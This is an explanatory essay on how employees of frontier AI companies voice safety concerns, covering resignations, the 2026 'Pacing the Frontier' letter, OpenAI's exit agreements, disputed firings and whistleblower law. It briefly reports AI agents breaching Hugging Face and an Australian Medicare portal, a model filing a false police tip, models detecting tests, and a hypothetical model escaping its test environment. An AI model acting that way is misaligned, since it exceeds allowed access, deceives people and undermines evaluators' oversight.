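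Several employees said that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and those with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would put profit first. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us".

This is good evidence of serious disagreement, but not of how widespread it is. The sources were anonymous, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. Anthropic and OpenAI together have about 16,000 staff, judging by LinkedIn profiles, so the views of two dozen people could be typical or rare.

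### Signing a joint letter

More than a thousand employees of several frontier developers had already expressed a milder version of the same concern in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It was published on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed the attack on Hugging Face. The signers wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun people's ability to control the results, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by Mowshowitz (writing as Zvi), reprints the full text.

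In their letter, they asked only that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that the world would need to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. News reports sometimes blurred this difference. KSL's *'Gambling with our lives'*, a CNN story from September, described the letter as urging the government to regulate AI and slow its pace.

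The request was modest enough that people who thought a slowdown was urgent could sign alongside people who only wanted the option of one. An OpenAI employee who described himself as firmly opposed to regulatory capture signed with reservations, as did a Google scientist who thought pacing could do more harm than good if governments attempted it carelessly.

The list grew from 1,134 people on the first day to 1,224 a day later, 1,324 by early August according to Willison, and nearly 1,400 by 9 September according to KSL. On the first evening the AI researcher Andrew Trask compared the number of signers with the number of people who listed each company as their employer on LinkedIn:

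| Employer | Signers | Staff on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares are rough. The staff figures include salespeople and recruiters, few of whom had reason to follow the debate, so the share among researchers was probably higher. Google's figure is harder to interpret because its signers included people from outside DeepMind, such as an executive at Google Cloud. Mowshowitz noted that far more than 4% of the best-known people had signed.

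Signing the letter was often not dissent in the usual sense, because Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed it. Employees risk little by signing a letter their company supports. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signers, almost a quarter, withheld their names, according to a copy of the list that a GitHub user saved that day. Some may have feared trouble at work, although people also stay anonymous to avoid publicity.

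A few signers criticized their own industry or employer much more directly in the comments beside their names. Swante Scholz of Google worried that the company was "contributing to AI race dynamics" that make catastrophe more likely. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager at Anthropic, called it "insane and suicidal" for the industry to try to build things smarter than humans when it cannot guarantee control over them.

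The main purpose of such a letter is to show people that others agree with them. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and is now chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it helped establish "common knowledge". A researcher who privately wants a slowdown may keep quiet if colleagues seem content. Once hundreds of colleagues have signed, speaking up seems less eccentric, and each company can see that its competitors' staff are worried too.

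Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the signers had been too polite. They began by saying that a dramatically better future was possible but not guaranteed. Soares compared this to engineers who disagree about whether a bridge's chance of collapsing is small or very large, and then issue a joint statement about better commutes. Mowshowitz also wanted stronger language but thought fewer people would have signed, and he is probably right.

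Employees have also used joint letters to make demands of their own companies. Nearly a thousand people at Google and OpenAI signed "We Will Not Be Divided" after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use. They urged their employers to resist the same pressure, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. Both companies were reportedly negotiating for the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. The signers were more at odds with management than people who asked Washington for help, because they were asking their employers to risk losing government work.

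### Leaving quietly

Many researchers leave without explaining themselves. Kokotajlo estimated that OpenAI's staff working on the safety of very advanced AI had fallen from about 30 people to about 16 by August 2024. He told Fortune that people were "individually giving up". He suspected that many of them shared his belief that OpenAI was fairly close to building human-level AI and wasn't ready for it.

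The weakness of a quiet exit is that neither the public nor the company can easily tell whether the researcher left over safety, a better salary or a quarrel with a manager. Some departing OpenAI staff had agreements that discouraged them from criticizing the company. For others, silence protects future job prospects and friendships with colleagues who stay.

Some researchers have left and voiced their concerns publicly afterwards. Steven Adler left OpenAI at the end of 2024 after four years but did not announce it until January 2025. He called the race to build human-level AI "a very risky gamble, with huge downside", and said no company had solved alignment, according to Fortune (2025). Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI before leaving, accused the company in March 2025 of rewriting the history of its approach to safety. Fortune (2025) reported that he thought a new company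 post favoured releasing models unless someone could prove they posed an immediate danger. Former employees can be good at checking a company's account of its past because they remember what it used to say.

### Leaving with a public warning

Leike's resignation is the best-known example from 2024. Lawfare quotes him as writing that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had been "struggling for compute". Later reports that OpenAI did not keep its computing pledge support the complaint about compute. Leike gave up the leadership of one of the industry's most prominent safety teams. OpenAI disbanded the team at once, so his departure and Sutskever's did not get it more compute. Leike moved to Anthropic, where he still worked when he signed the 2026 letter.

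At least four prominent people publicly left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within about a week in February 2026, according to Tech Brew (2026). Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in a letter that he constantly felt "pressures to set aside what matters most". The letter was sincere in tone but hard for anyone to check or act on. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, objected in The New York Times to the company's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT, given how much people confide in it. Her complaint was about a specific decision that outsiders could examine and OpenAI could reverse.

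Coxon reached a much larger audience. The 27-year-old had worked for three years, at OpenAI and then Anthropic, on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He was a capabilities researcher, not a member of a safety team. On 8 September he wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology might wipe out humanity before 2030. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". His post had more than 150 million views within two days, according to Fortune (2026).

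Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had spent four months at Anthropic and left two months before any of his shares would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. That answers the suspicion that talk of extinction is advertising, at least in his case. He also said he was leaving the industry and called on other employees to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

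Coxon's evidence was narrower than the headlines suggested. He could report at first hand what his colleagues believed and that models can now detect when people are testing them. But he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors. He expected it to, because he thought a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought the companies' safety work was genuine but inadequate given the pressure they were under. Fortune complained that warnings like his leave the public anxious and unsure what to do.

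Robinson helped draft OpenAI's safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for twelve frontier model launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). On 3 October he published the essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" in The Atlantic.

OpenAI practises what it calls iterative deployment, releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. Robinson argued that this method guarantees occasional failures, and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. An early chatbot that misbehaved might embarrass the company, but agents in 2026 broke into other companies' computers. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants and busy airports, with several layers of protection so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. He wrote that he had never met a colleague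 at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri answered that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". He also listed changes to security, training, outside evaluation and monitoring. OpenAI had just ended its second pause of the year. But the reply doesn't address Robinson's main objection, that the company waits for accidents before it improves its safeguards, because both pauses followed accidents.

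### Agreeing in public and staying

Evan Hubinger, a senior alignment researcher at Anthropic, responded to Coxon's resignation by writing that Coxon was correct. Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* quotes him as writing, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and putting the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. (CNN reported his estimate as under 10%, apparently misreading the greater-than sign.) Hubinger also said that Anthropic meant well but had no plan for keeping superintelligence under control.

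Hubinger soon added that, according to Anthropic's risk report, present systems had little chance of gaining such power. A spokesperson said the company had always been open about AI's "enormous benefits and unprecedented risks" and built models with some of the industry's strongest safeguards. Hubinger kept his job, which suggests that Anthropic tolerates much public candour. But his chief executive also describes the danger he was describing, and Anthropic might be less tolerant of an employee who revealed a specific failure.

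His statement carried weight because he was senior, still had access to the models and had no grievance. It was also odd coming from someone who was staying. Newport found the replies from people still working in the industry more shocking than the resignation. People who stay usually give the reason Carlsmith gave for joining Anthropic, that their own work might reduce the danger. Outsiders can't easily check that claim.

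### Starting a competitor or an independent group

The most consequential departure was in 2021, when seven OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic. They were concerned that OpenAI's leaders put commercial growth ahead of safety, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026). They gave up their jobs and their influence over OpenAI, and took on the risk of a start-up. Anthropic's listing later made all of them extremely rich.

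Dissenters who found a company can set its safety policy themselves. Anthropic's founders, who started the company in 2021, wrote a policy that competitors soon imitated. But they also added another strong competitor to the race, and OpenAI lost seven people who might have argued for caution there. No one can test which effect was larger.

Coxon's complaint about Anthropic in 2026 was similar to the one Anthropic's founders had made about OpenAI five years earlier. If both complaints were right, more cautious leaders still face pressure to race, because they have competitors and need money for computing power.

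Kokotajlo now publishes forecasts and plans for AI development as part of an independent group, including *AI 2027* and *AI 2040: Plan A*. Such a group can recommend a halt without losing sales, but its members no longer have access to unreleased models, and their knowledge of what companies do internally soon goes out of date.

### Whether dissent changed anything

Amodei published his call for a slowdown on 12 September, four days after Coxon's and Hubinger's posts. Anthropic had said in August that it didn't need to slow down, so its position changed within a few weeks. The posts may have contributed to the change. They put Amodei in an awkward position because one of his senior researchers had just told millions of people that the company had no adequate plan.

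Several other things could explain the change. Amodei had signed the joint letter in July. On 7 September, the day before Coxon resigned, Pachocki warned that AI's abilities were growing faster than researchers' ability to monitor and control them. Amodei himself cited the recent speed of progress and the behaviour of OpenAI's agents. Four days is also a short time to develop a plan for the whole industry, though long enough to finish a draft and publish it early. Dated drafts or messages between Amodei and his staff would be much better evidence than the order of events.

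Altman called the attack on Hugging Face the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). This suggests that an accident changed his mind when years of resignations hadn't. Researchers' earlier warnings about such accidents may still have helped him see what this one meant.

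The order of events is a poor guide to cause in Anthropic's case too. The company announced a six-week delay to its next training run on 30 November, six days after Mills reported the rift between researchers and executives. But its spokesperson had already mentioned delays to a recent model's pretraining in reply to that report. If this was the same delay, the decision came before the article, although employees' arguments inside the company could have helped bring it about.

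The joint letter has had no clear effect on its intended audience. In September, President Trump dismissed the idea of a slowdown, and the accord the labs signed at the White House later that month was voluntary. The letter did change some opinions. Kokotajlo, for example, became noticeably more optimistic that the world would handle AI wisely, partly because so many employees were willing to sign.

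The most effective employee revolt at an AI company brought Altman back to OpenAI in November 2023. The staff weren't asking for more caution, but their success shows how much power employees have when they act together and have somewhere else to go. OpenAI's safety researchers instead left one at a time, and managers could absorb each loss of about 3% of a group of 30. If the fourteen who left by August 2024 had threatened to leave together, OpenAI would have faced losing nearly half the group. Even then they would have had less leverage than the whole staff, because a company can keep selling products for some time without its long-term safety researchers.

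### Choosing between staying and leaving

Researchers who stay keep their access to unreleased models, a say in decisions and a large income. They may also prevent someone less careful from taking the job. OpenAI didn't cancel its next launch when Robinson left, and someone else now has to oversee its safety reports.

The effect of replacing a careful safety reviewer with a less careful one depends on how often managers fix the flaws that reviewers report. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company's models have ten dangerous flaws a year, of which the careful reviewer would find eight and the replacement five. If managers fix every reported flaw, three more flaws are fixed each year if the careful reviewer stays. If managers fix only a quarter of them, the difference is less than one flaw a year, so a public warning needs to achieve much less to justify losing the job.

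Repeated departures can also change who is left. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, argues that "careerists" replaced many of the careful people who left OpenAI. If so, each departure leaves fewer colleagues to support the next objection, as Hirschman's theory predicts. Many OpenAI employees signed the 2026 letter, which is evidence that concern about safety survived there, at least in a mild form.

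Researchers who leave gain credibility, especially when they give something up, and they can speak more freely. They lose that credibility over time because they can't describe models the company has built since they left. Hubinger, who has stayed at Anthropic, knows what the company is doing now, but a sceptic can point out that it pays him, and a supporter can cite his presence as proof that it takes safety seriously.

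Robinson wrote in his essay that perhaps he "should have stayed and fought". He concluded that much of the solution lay in stronger incentives "from outside the company". If he is right, whether employees stay or leave matters less than whether they give outsiders something specific to act on, such as a failure they can investigate or a rule they can adopt.

### Handling a personal stake

Researchers who own shares can disclose them, give them up, sell them, donate them or step back from certain decisions. Disclosure is the easiest, but it only lets other people allow for a bias and doesn't remove it. Coxon, who criticised both Anthropic and OpenAI, told Axios that he had no vested Anthropic shares but still held equity in OpenAI. Robinson revealed that he had hired a public relations firm and wrote that "the decision to speak out is mine alone", according to Bot Mutiny. Dean Ball's signature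 on the July letter shows that he now works for OpenAI, which could benefit from the kind of liability shield he proposed for certified AI developers.

Giving up shares removes the incentive, but it is expensive, and much more so for some people than for others. Coxon left before his Anthropic shares vested. Axios noted that earlier researchers who resigned over safety had presumably already earned theirs. Someone who can afford to give up the money isn't necessarily more honest than someone who supports a family on it.

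Donating shares reduces an employee's personal stake. The hypothetical employee with 10,000 Anthropic shares would lose nearly $99,000 if reporting a bad test result cut the share price by 10%. If that employee had already given away 80% of the shares, the loss would be about $20,000. A pledge to donate later is less effective. Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but until they do, a higher share price means more money for causes they care about, and they can want that as much as other people want money for themselves.

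Selling their shares would solve the problem for employees who want to keep the money, but the timing is difficult. They usually have to wait months after a stock-market listing before they can sell. Insider-trading law also forbids them to trade on important information that the public doesn't have, and a safety researcher who has just seen an alarming test result may have such information. One solution is to schedule automatic sales before learning anything alarming.

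Recusal means stepping aside from a decision because one has a stake in it. A researcher who owns many shares in the company could test a new model and let someone without shares decide whether to release it. This works only if someone at the company has no shares and understands the tests. If the company pays its whole safety team in shares, everyone qualified to decide has the same conflict. Recusal would then require an outside evaluator with the authority to make the decision.

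## Whistleblowing at AI companies and what followed

Whistleblowing means disclosing inside information about wrongdoing or danger to someone who may be able to act on it. The six people who told Fortune that OpenAI's superalignment team never received its promised computing power were whistleblowers in this sense, because they revealed something outsiders could not have known and could then ask the company about. Most of the researchers who resigned publicly were not. Jacob Coxon, for example, described his fears publicly but said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety.

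Employees can usually state an opinion without breaking the rules, but those who disclose inside information may breach a confidentiality agreement, which gives the company a reason to dismiss or sue them whatever the information was about.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

For years, people leaving OpenAI received what looked like a standard release of legal claims. By signing it, they promised never to criticise the company and not to reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all the shares they had already earned. Kelsey Piper broke the story at the news site Vox, and Willison (2024) quotes the main passage of the article.

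Mowshowitz (2024), in *OpenAI Fallout*, reviews the documents that Vox obtained. OpenAI gave people seven days to sign, although their original contracts allowed 60, and discouraged them from consulting a lawyer. It extended the deadline when they pushed back. When some objected to the threat to cancel their shares, OpenAI warned that it might instead exclude them from future tender offers, which are sales that a private company arranges so that shareholders can cash out. Without these sales, the shares would have been hard to sell.

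The secrecy clause prevented people who had signed from warning those who left later. The arrangement became public only after Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had joined in 2022, refused to sign. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* puts the shares he risked at about $2 million, and other estimates are slightly lower. He thought the shares made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. He still had to keep the confidentiality promise he had made when he was hired, so refusing left him free to criticise OpenAI but not to reveal its secrets.

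Vox published its first report on 17 May 2024. The next day, Altman wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the clause should never have been in its documents. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces his apology, in which he wrote that he "did not know this was happening". On 22 May, Vox published more documents, including company papers signed by Altman that allowed OpenAI to take back shares.

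Altman may have signed without reading the clause, since executives sign long documents written by lawyers, but Mowshowitz finds it implausible that he didn't know about it. OpenAI said it had noticed the problem in February, yet it was still using the same language on 29 April.

On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, whether or not they had signed. It also promised to remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard paperwork and to release former staff from it, unless it also bound the company. "We're incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now," a spokesperson said, according to NBC Los Angeles (2024). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered a majority of past employees.

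OpenAI's full reversal took six days. The company had known about the problem for about three months but gave up the clause only after the press reports, so the reversal is much better evidence than the resignations that a disclosure changed a company's conduct.

A lawyer who writes such agreements told Mowshowitz that asking shareholders not to criticise a company was mostly standard practice, and that it would be surprising if Anthropic didn't do the same. But the lawyer thought that a seven-day deadline was unacceptable and a release of claims should not become a lifelong ban on criticism.

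OpenAI's defence that it never took anyone's shares is also weaker than it sounds, because a threat can silence people without being carried out. Suppose a former employee with $2 million in shares thinks there is a 10% chance (an invented figure) that the company will cancel them after a critical post. The post then has an expected cost of $200,000, which would keep most people quiet. A March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that broad secrecy agreements discourage reporting even when no court would enforce them, because employees don't know they are unenforceable.

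Mowshowitz also noted that OpenAI had not promised to let critics take part in tender offers, so it still had a way to put pressure on them.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI's retreat, 13 current and former employees of frontier developers published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They argued that the companies know far more than anyone else about the dangers of their systems and have financial reasons to avoid oversight. They also argued that until governments can supervise the companies, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. But the law mostly protects people who report illegal acts, and much of what worried the signers was legal.

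They asked companies to make four promises:

1. They would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity.
2. They would create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organization.
3. They would also let employees raise concerns with the public, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
4. They would not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

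The fourth promise is the most controversial because it would sometimes excuse a leak. The signers limited it by accepting that employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and that they should use the anonymous process first once a company had an adequate one.

Eleven of the signers had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to sign openly. The four who still worked at OpenAI all withheld their names. Their anonymity supports the signers' claim that employees feared retaliation, although OpenAI had by then promised not to cancel anyone's vested shares.

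### The complaint to the securities regulator

In a letter dated 1 July 2024, a representative of "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, to investigate OpenAI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's severance, secrecy and employment agreements could penalise staff who reported concerns to federal regulators. An SEC rule forbids companies to impede such reports, and a company can break the rule merely by imposing an agreement that does so.

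Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican who has long campaigned against such agreements, followed up a month later by asking Altman how many employees had requested OpenAI's permission to give information to federal authorities, whether the company had granted it, and how many SEC investigations OpenAI had faced (Grassley, 2024).

OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected the right to raise issues with any government agency and that it had already updated its documents. But it had not yet given Grassley's staff the agreements they requested in July, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024).

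The outcome of the SEC complaint isn't publicly known. The SEC may have found no violation, taken no action because OpenAI had already changed its agreements, or never finished looking into the complaint. It still enforces the rule against other companies. In May 2026 it fined the retailer Foot Locker over separation agreements that discouraged senior staff from reporting to the SEC, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026).

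Grassley's letter also drew on a more specific disclosure by employees, who had told The Washington Post that OpenAI rushed the safety tests of its GPT-4o model to meet a launch date in May 2024. A company representative admitted that OpenAI had "squeezed" the tests into a week. A spokesperson said the launch had been stressful but that the company "didn't cut corners". Both sides agreed that the tests were fast, so outsiders could debate whether a week was enough.

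### Disputed dismissals

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its superalignment team, in 2024. *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn*, a commentary from that June, summarizes his account and warns that it is only one side of the story. Aschenbrenner had refused to sign the staff letter demanding that the board resign after it fired Altman. He later wrote a memo criticising OpenAI's security. After a major security incident, he shared the memo with the board, and the company reprimanded him. He said OpenAI then looked for a reason to dismiss him and accused him of leaking information. He replied that the information was not secret and that colleagues often shared similar material. OpenAI later told The New York Times that it had not dismissed him over the concerns he raised.

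In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotica, and had raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for discriminating against a male colleague. Beiermeister called the accusation "absolutely false", according to The Currency's *OpenAI executive who opposed adult mode fired for sexual discrimination*. OpenAI said she had made valuable contributions and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

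OpenAI fired three more safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak, around the beginning of October. In a public letter on 8 October, they accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety, according to AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Huo's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that they also said OpenAI had punished them for being outspoken. OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

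Like OpenAI, xAI has faced such a claim. A former engineer sued xAI in a California court, alleging that it fired him after he repeatedly warned about Grok's safety and bias, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*.

### Why retaliation is hard to prove

In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out that almost nobody can prove whether Beiermeister's dismissal was retaliation. An employee has to show why managers acted, but the managers hold most of the relevant emails and personnel files. All three favour stronger protection, and Koch runs a nonprofit that advises employees of frontier developers.

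Timing is weak evidence. Beiermeister lost her job within weeks of objecting to a launch, but companies also dismiss people for reasons unrelated to anything they have said. Suppose a company dismisses 3% of its staff each year for ordinary reasons, and 100 employees raise safety concerns. About three of them would lose their jobs even if nobody retaliated. If managers also dismiss two people for speaking up, five can plausibly claim retaliation, and outsiders can't tell which two are right. (These figures are invented.)

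A dismissal for leaking is especially hard to judge because the same act can both alert others to a problem and breach company policy. An employee who shows a worrying document to someone outside a small group may have broken a real rule, and the managers may also be glad to lose a critic. The best test would be to compare the dismissal with how the company treated people who broke the same rule but had not criticised the company. If OpenAI gave those people only a warning, it would be much more likely that the dismissal was retaliation. OpenAI could publish this comparison without naming anyone.

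A dismissal can frighten other employees even if it was justified. The three researchers said theirs might have a "chilling" effect, according to *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026). Colleagues who can't tell whether the company was punishing a leak or a warning may decide it is safest to say nothing.

### Thirty whistleblowers in other fields

Too few people have blown the whistle on AI companies for anyone to calculate how often such whistleblowers suffer retaliation, so Beri and Baker (2026) studied other fields in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers compiled by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a charity that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy.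 Beri typically spent an hour and a half to three hours on each case, using interviews and news reports to fill in 58 pieces of information.

| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| The whistleblower worked for the organization | At least 90% |
| The whistleblower had a moral motive | At least 87% |
| The whistleblower had a grudge | At least 33% |
| Someone retaliated | 57–67% |
| The whistleblower's career suffered | 43–57% |
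| The employer unjustly dismissed the whistleblower | 20–30% |
| The whistleblower sought anonymity | 13% |

The figures are ranges because some information is missing. Retaliation was clear in 17 cases, or 57%, and the higher figure also counts three unclear cases. Motives overlap, so a person with a grudge could also have had a moral reason. Beri and Baker tried not to take whistleblowers' own descriptions of their motives at face value, but they still had to judge motives from published accounts.

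Half the whistleblowers first reported to someone inside the organization. By their last report, at least 83% had gone to someone outside it. Many had feared retaliation or the disapproval of colleagues, and at least 40% had doubted that anyone would act.

These figures describe famous cases, which may differ greatly from ordinary ones. Suppose 1,000 people report wrongdoing and employers retaliate against 200 of them. Journalists cover 30% of the cases with retaliation, because they make better stories, but only 5% of the rest. That makes 60 famous cases with retaliation and 40 without. A researcher who sampled only the famous cases would find a retaliation rate of 60%, three times the true rate of 20%. (These numbers are also invented.)

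Fame probably distorts the figure for anonymity even more, because anonymous whistleblowers are less likely to appear on a list. Beri and Baker acknowledge this, and also that all the whistleblowers in their sample succeeded in getting a report through. The sample therefore can't show how many people saw something wrong and kept quiet, or which circumstances led others to report it.

The move from internal to external reports could partly result from the same bias towards famous cases, since an employee is unlikely to become famous if a manager fixes the fault as soon as they mention it. However, Beri and Baker cite a study without this bias that found the same pattern, and a study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers that also found mainly moral motives. Those two findings are therefore more reliable than the retaliation rate.

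Even a random sample of 30 would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points on either side of 57%. AI researchers may also face different risks than the people in the study did. They can find new jobs more easily than most, but they may have far more money tied up in shares that their employer controls.

### When companies publish their own incidents

Insiders might matter less if companies reported their own failures promptly. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune. Anthropic published an account of unintended actions by Claude the same month. These disclosures embarrassed both companies, which counts in their favour.

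In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government learned of it only in September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip did no harm because it went to spam, but the police objected to a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it, according to Fortune.

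A whistleblower could have shortened these delays only if someone at the company already knew about the incident. Suppose a company takes 50 days to notice an incident and another 10 to report it. A whistleblower could save at most the last 10 days, while better monitoring could save most of the first 50. Neither delay is good evidence of a cover-up without company records showing when staff found out, because an outside investigator would need those records to tell slow detection from deliberate silence.

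Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, argues that AI labs alone decide, for now, what the public learns about their safety incidents. Laws that require incident reports limit this control, but officials still depend on companies to recognize incidents and describe them accurately. In August, Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI for its logs of the incidents it had disclosed in July. Casar (2026) complained that the company answered his questions without releasing the logs. The answers did reveal security errors by OpenAI and by the makers of software it relied on, so official questions can produce new information even when a company withholds some.

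Incident reports also leave out much of what whistleblowers have revealed. OpenAI's exit agreements, the superalignment team's shortage of chips and the week of tests for GPT-4o resulted from managers' decisions, not model failures. A company could report every escaped agent within a day and never mention such decisions. Insiders are therefore most useful for showing how a company makes decisions and for checking whether its incident reports are complete.

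### Leaks that expose secrets or mislead

Companies have good reasons to keep some information secret. Ben Gantt, a Harvard law student who favours stronger protection for AI whistleblowers, accepts that lawmakers must also protect legitimate trade secrets. Safety campaigners have their own reasons to worry about leaks. A leaked training method could help a careless competitor catch up, and a public description of weak security could help thieves steal a model.

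These dangers depend on who receives the information. Aschenbrenner gave his security memo to the board, which could have acted on it without alerting potential thieves. A regulator could also examine a confidential document without publishing it. The objection therefore applies most strongly to posting documents online, and much less to reporting confidentially to someone with the power to investigate.

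A leak can also be accurate but misleading. An employee may see one alarming test and not know that colleagues have fixed the problem, or may describe a model's behaviour in an artificial test as if it had happened in ordinary use. The company may be unable to correct the story without revealing more secrets. A whistleblower with a grudge might leave out facts that favour the employer, though their claims may still be true.

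Investigators can reduce this risk by checking reports before anyone acts on them. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 whistleblowers. Many of the other tips may have been honest or even correct without leading to a penalty. Beri and Baker argue that a false tip does little harm if investigators reject it, but that punishing companies over false tips would give them less reason to obey the law.

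But checking tips takes staff. Critics say only about 30 to 50 people sift the SEC's tips, which is roughly 500 to 830 tips per person each year. An office for AI would probably receive fewer, but its staff would have to understand unreleased models well enough to recognize a real danger, and the people who know the most about those models work for the companies.

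## What the law protects when an AI employee speaks up

Officials need the people who build and test AI models to report dangerous ones, and laws against retaliation aim to make reporting safer. But most of these laws protect only people who report illegal acts, as the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter complained.

### An engineer with a worrying test result

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco is testing an unreleased model. In 6 of 100 runs, the model finds a flaw in the test environment and connects to the internet. The engineer believes the model could break into other organizations' computers and cause $40 million in damage. Managers study the results, decide the risk is acceptable and continue the tests. The company has broken no law. These figures are invented, but an OpenAI model did reach Hugging Face's systems in 2026.

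The engineer wants to warn a government agency without losing the job, but no general federal law protects private-sector employees who give such warnings. Congress has passed separate laws for particular industries, often after a disaster. Sayidali and colleagues point out that the Enron fraud led to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the 2008 financial crisis led to the Dodd-Frank Act. Another law protects railway workers who report hazardous conditions, but AI workers have no equivalent.

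Courts in many states also stop employers from firing people for reasons that violate a clear public policy. But LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* warns that even with a lawyer's help, an employee often can't predict whether a court will apply this rule.

### California

LawAI considers section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code the most important existing protection for people at frontier developers, most of which have their headquarters in the state. It protects employees who report a violation of federal, state or local law to a government agency, or to someone inside the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. They only need to reasonably believe that a violation occurred, so they are still protected if they turn out to be wrong. The engineer doesn't think the company has broken any law, so the section doesn't apply.

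California presumes that an employer who punishes someone within 90 days of such a report is retaliating, unless the employer can show otherwise. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) want Congress to adopt the same rule for AI workers nationwide.

SB 53, the state's 2025 AI safety law, protects some reports of danger even when nobody has broken a law. The danger must come from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of a few listed forms, including a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. The engineer's model fits both descriptions, but $40 million is only 4% of the damage threshold. If the model could reach a power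 grid, the engineer could argue that a much larger disaster was foreseeable.

This part of SB 53 covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who tests models for dangerous behaviour should qualify, but a colleague who maintains the servers and notices the same flaw might not. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

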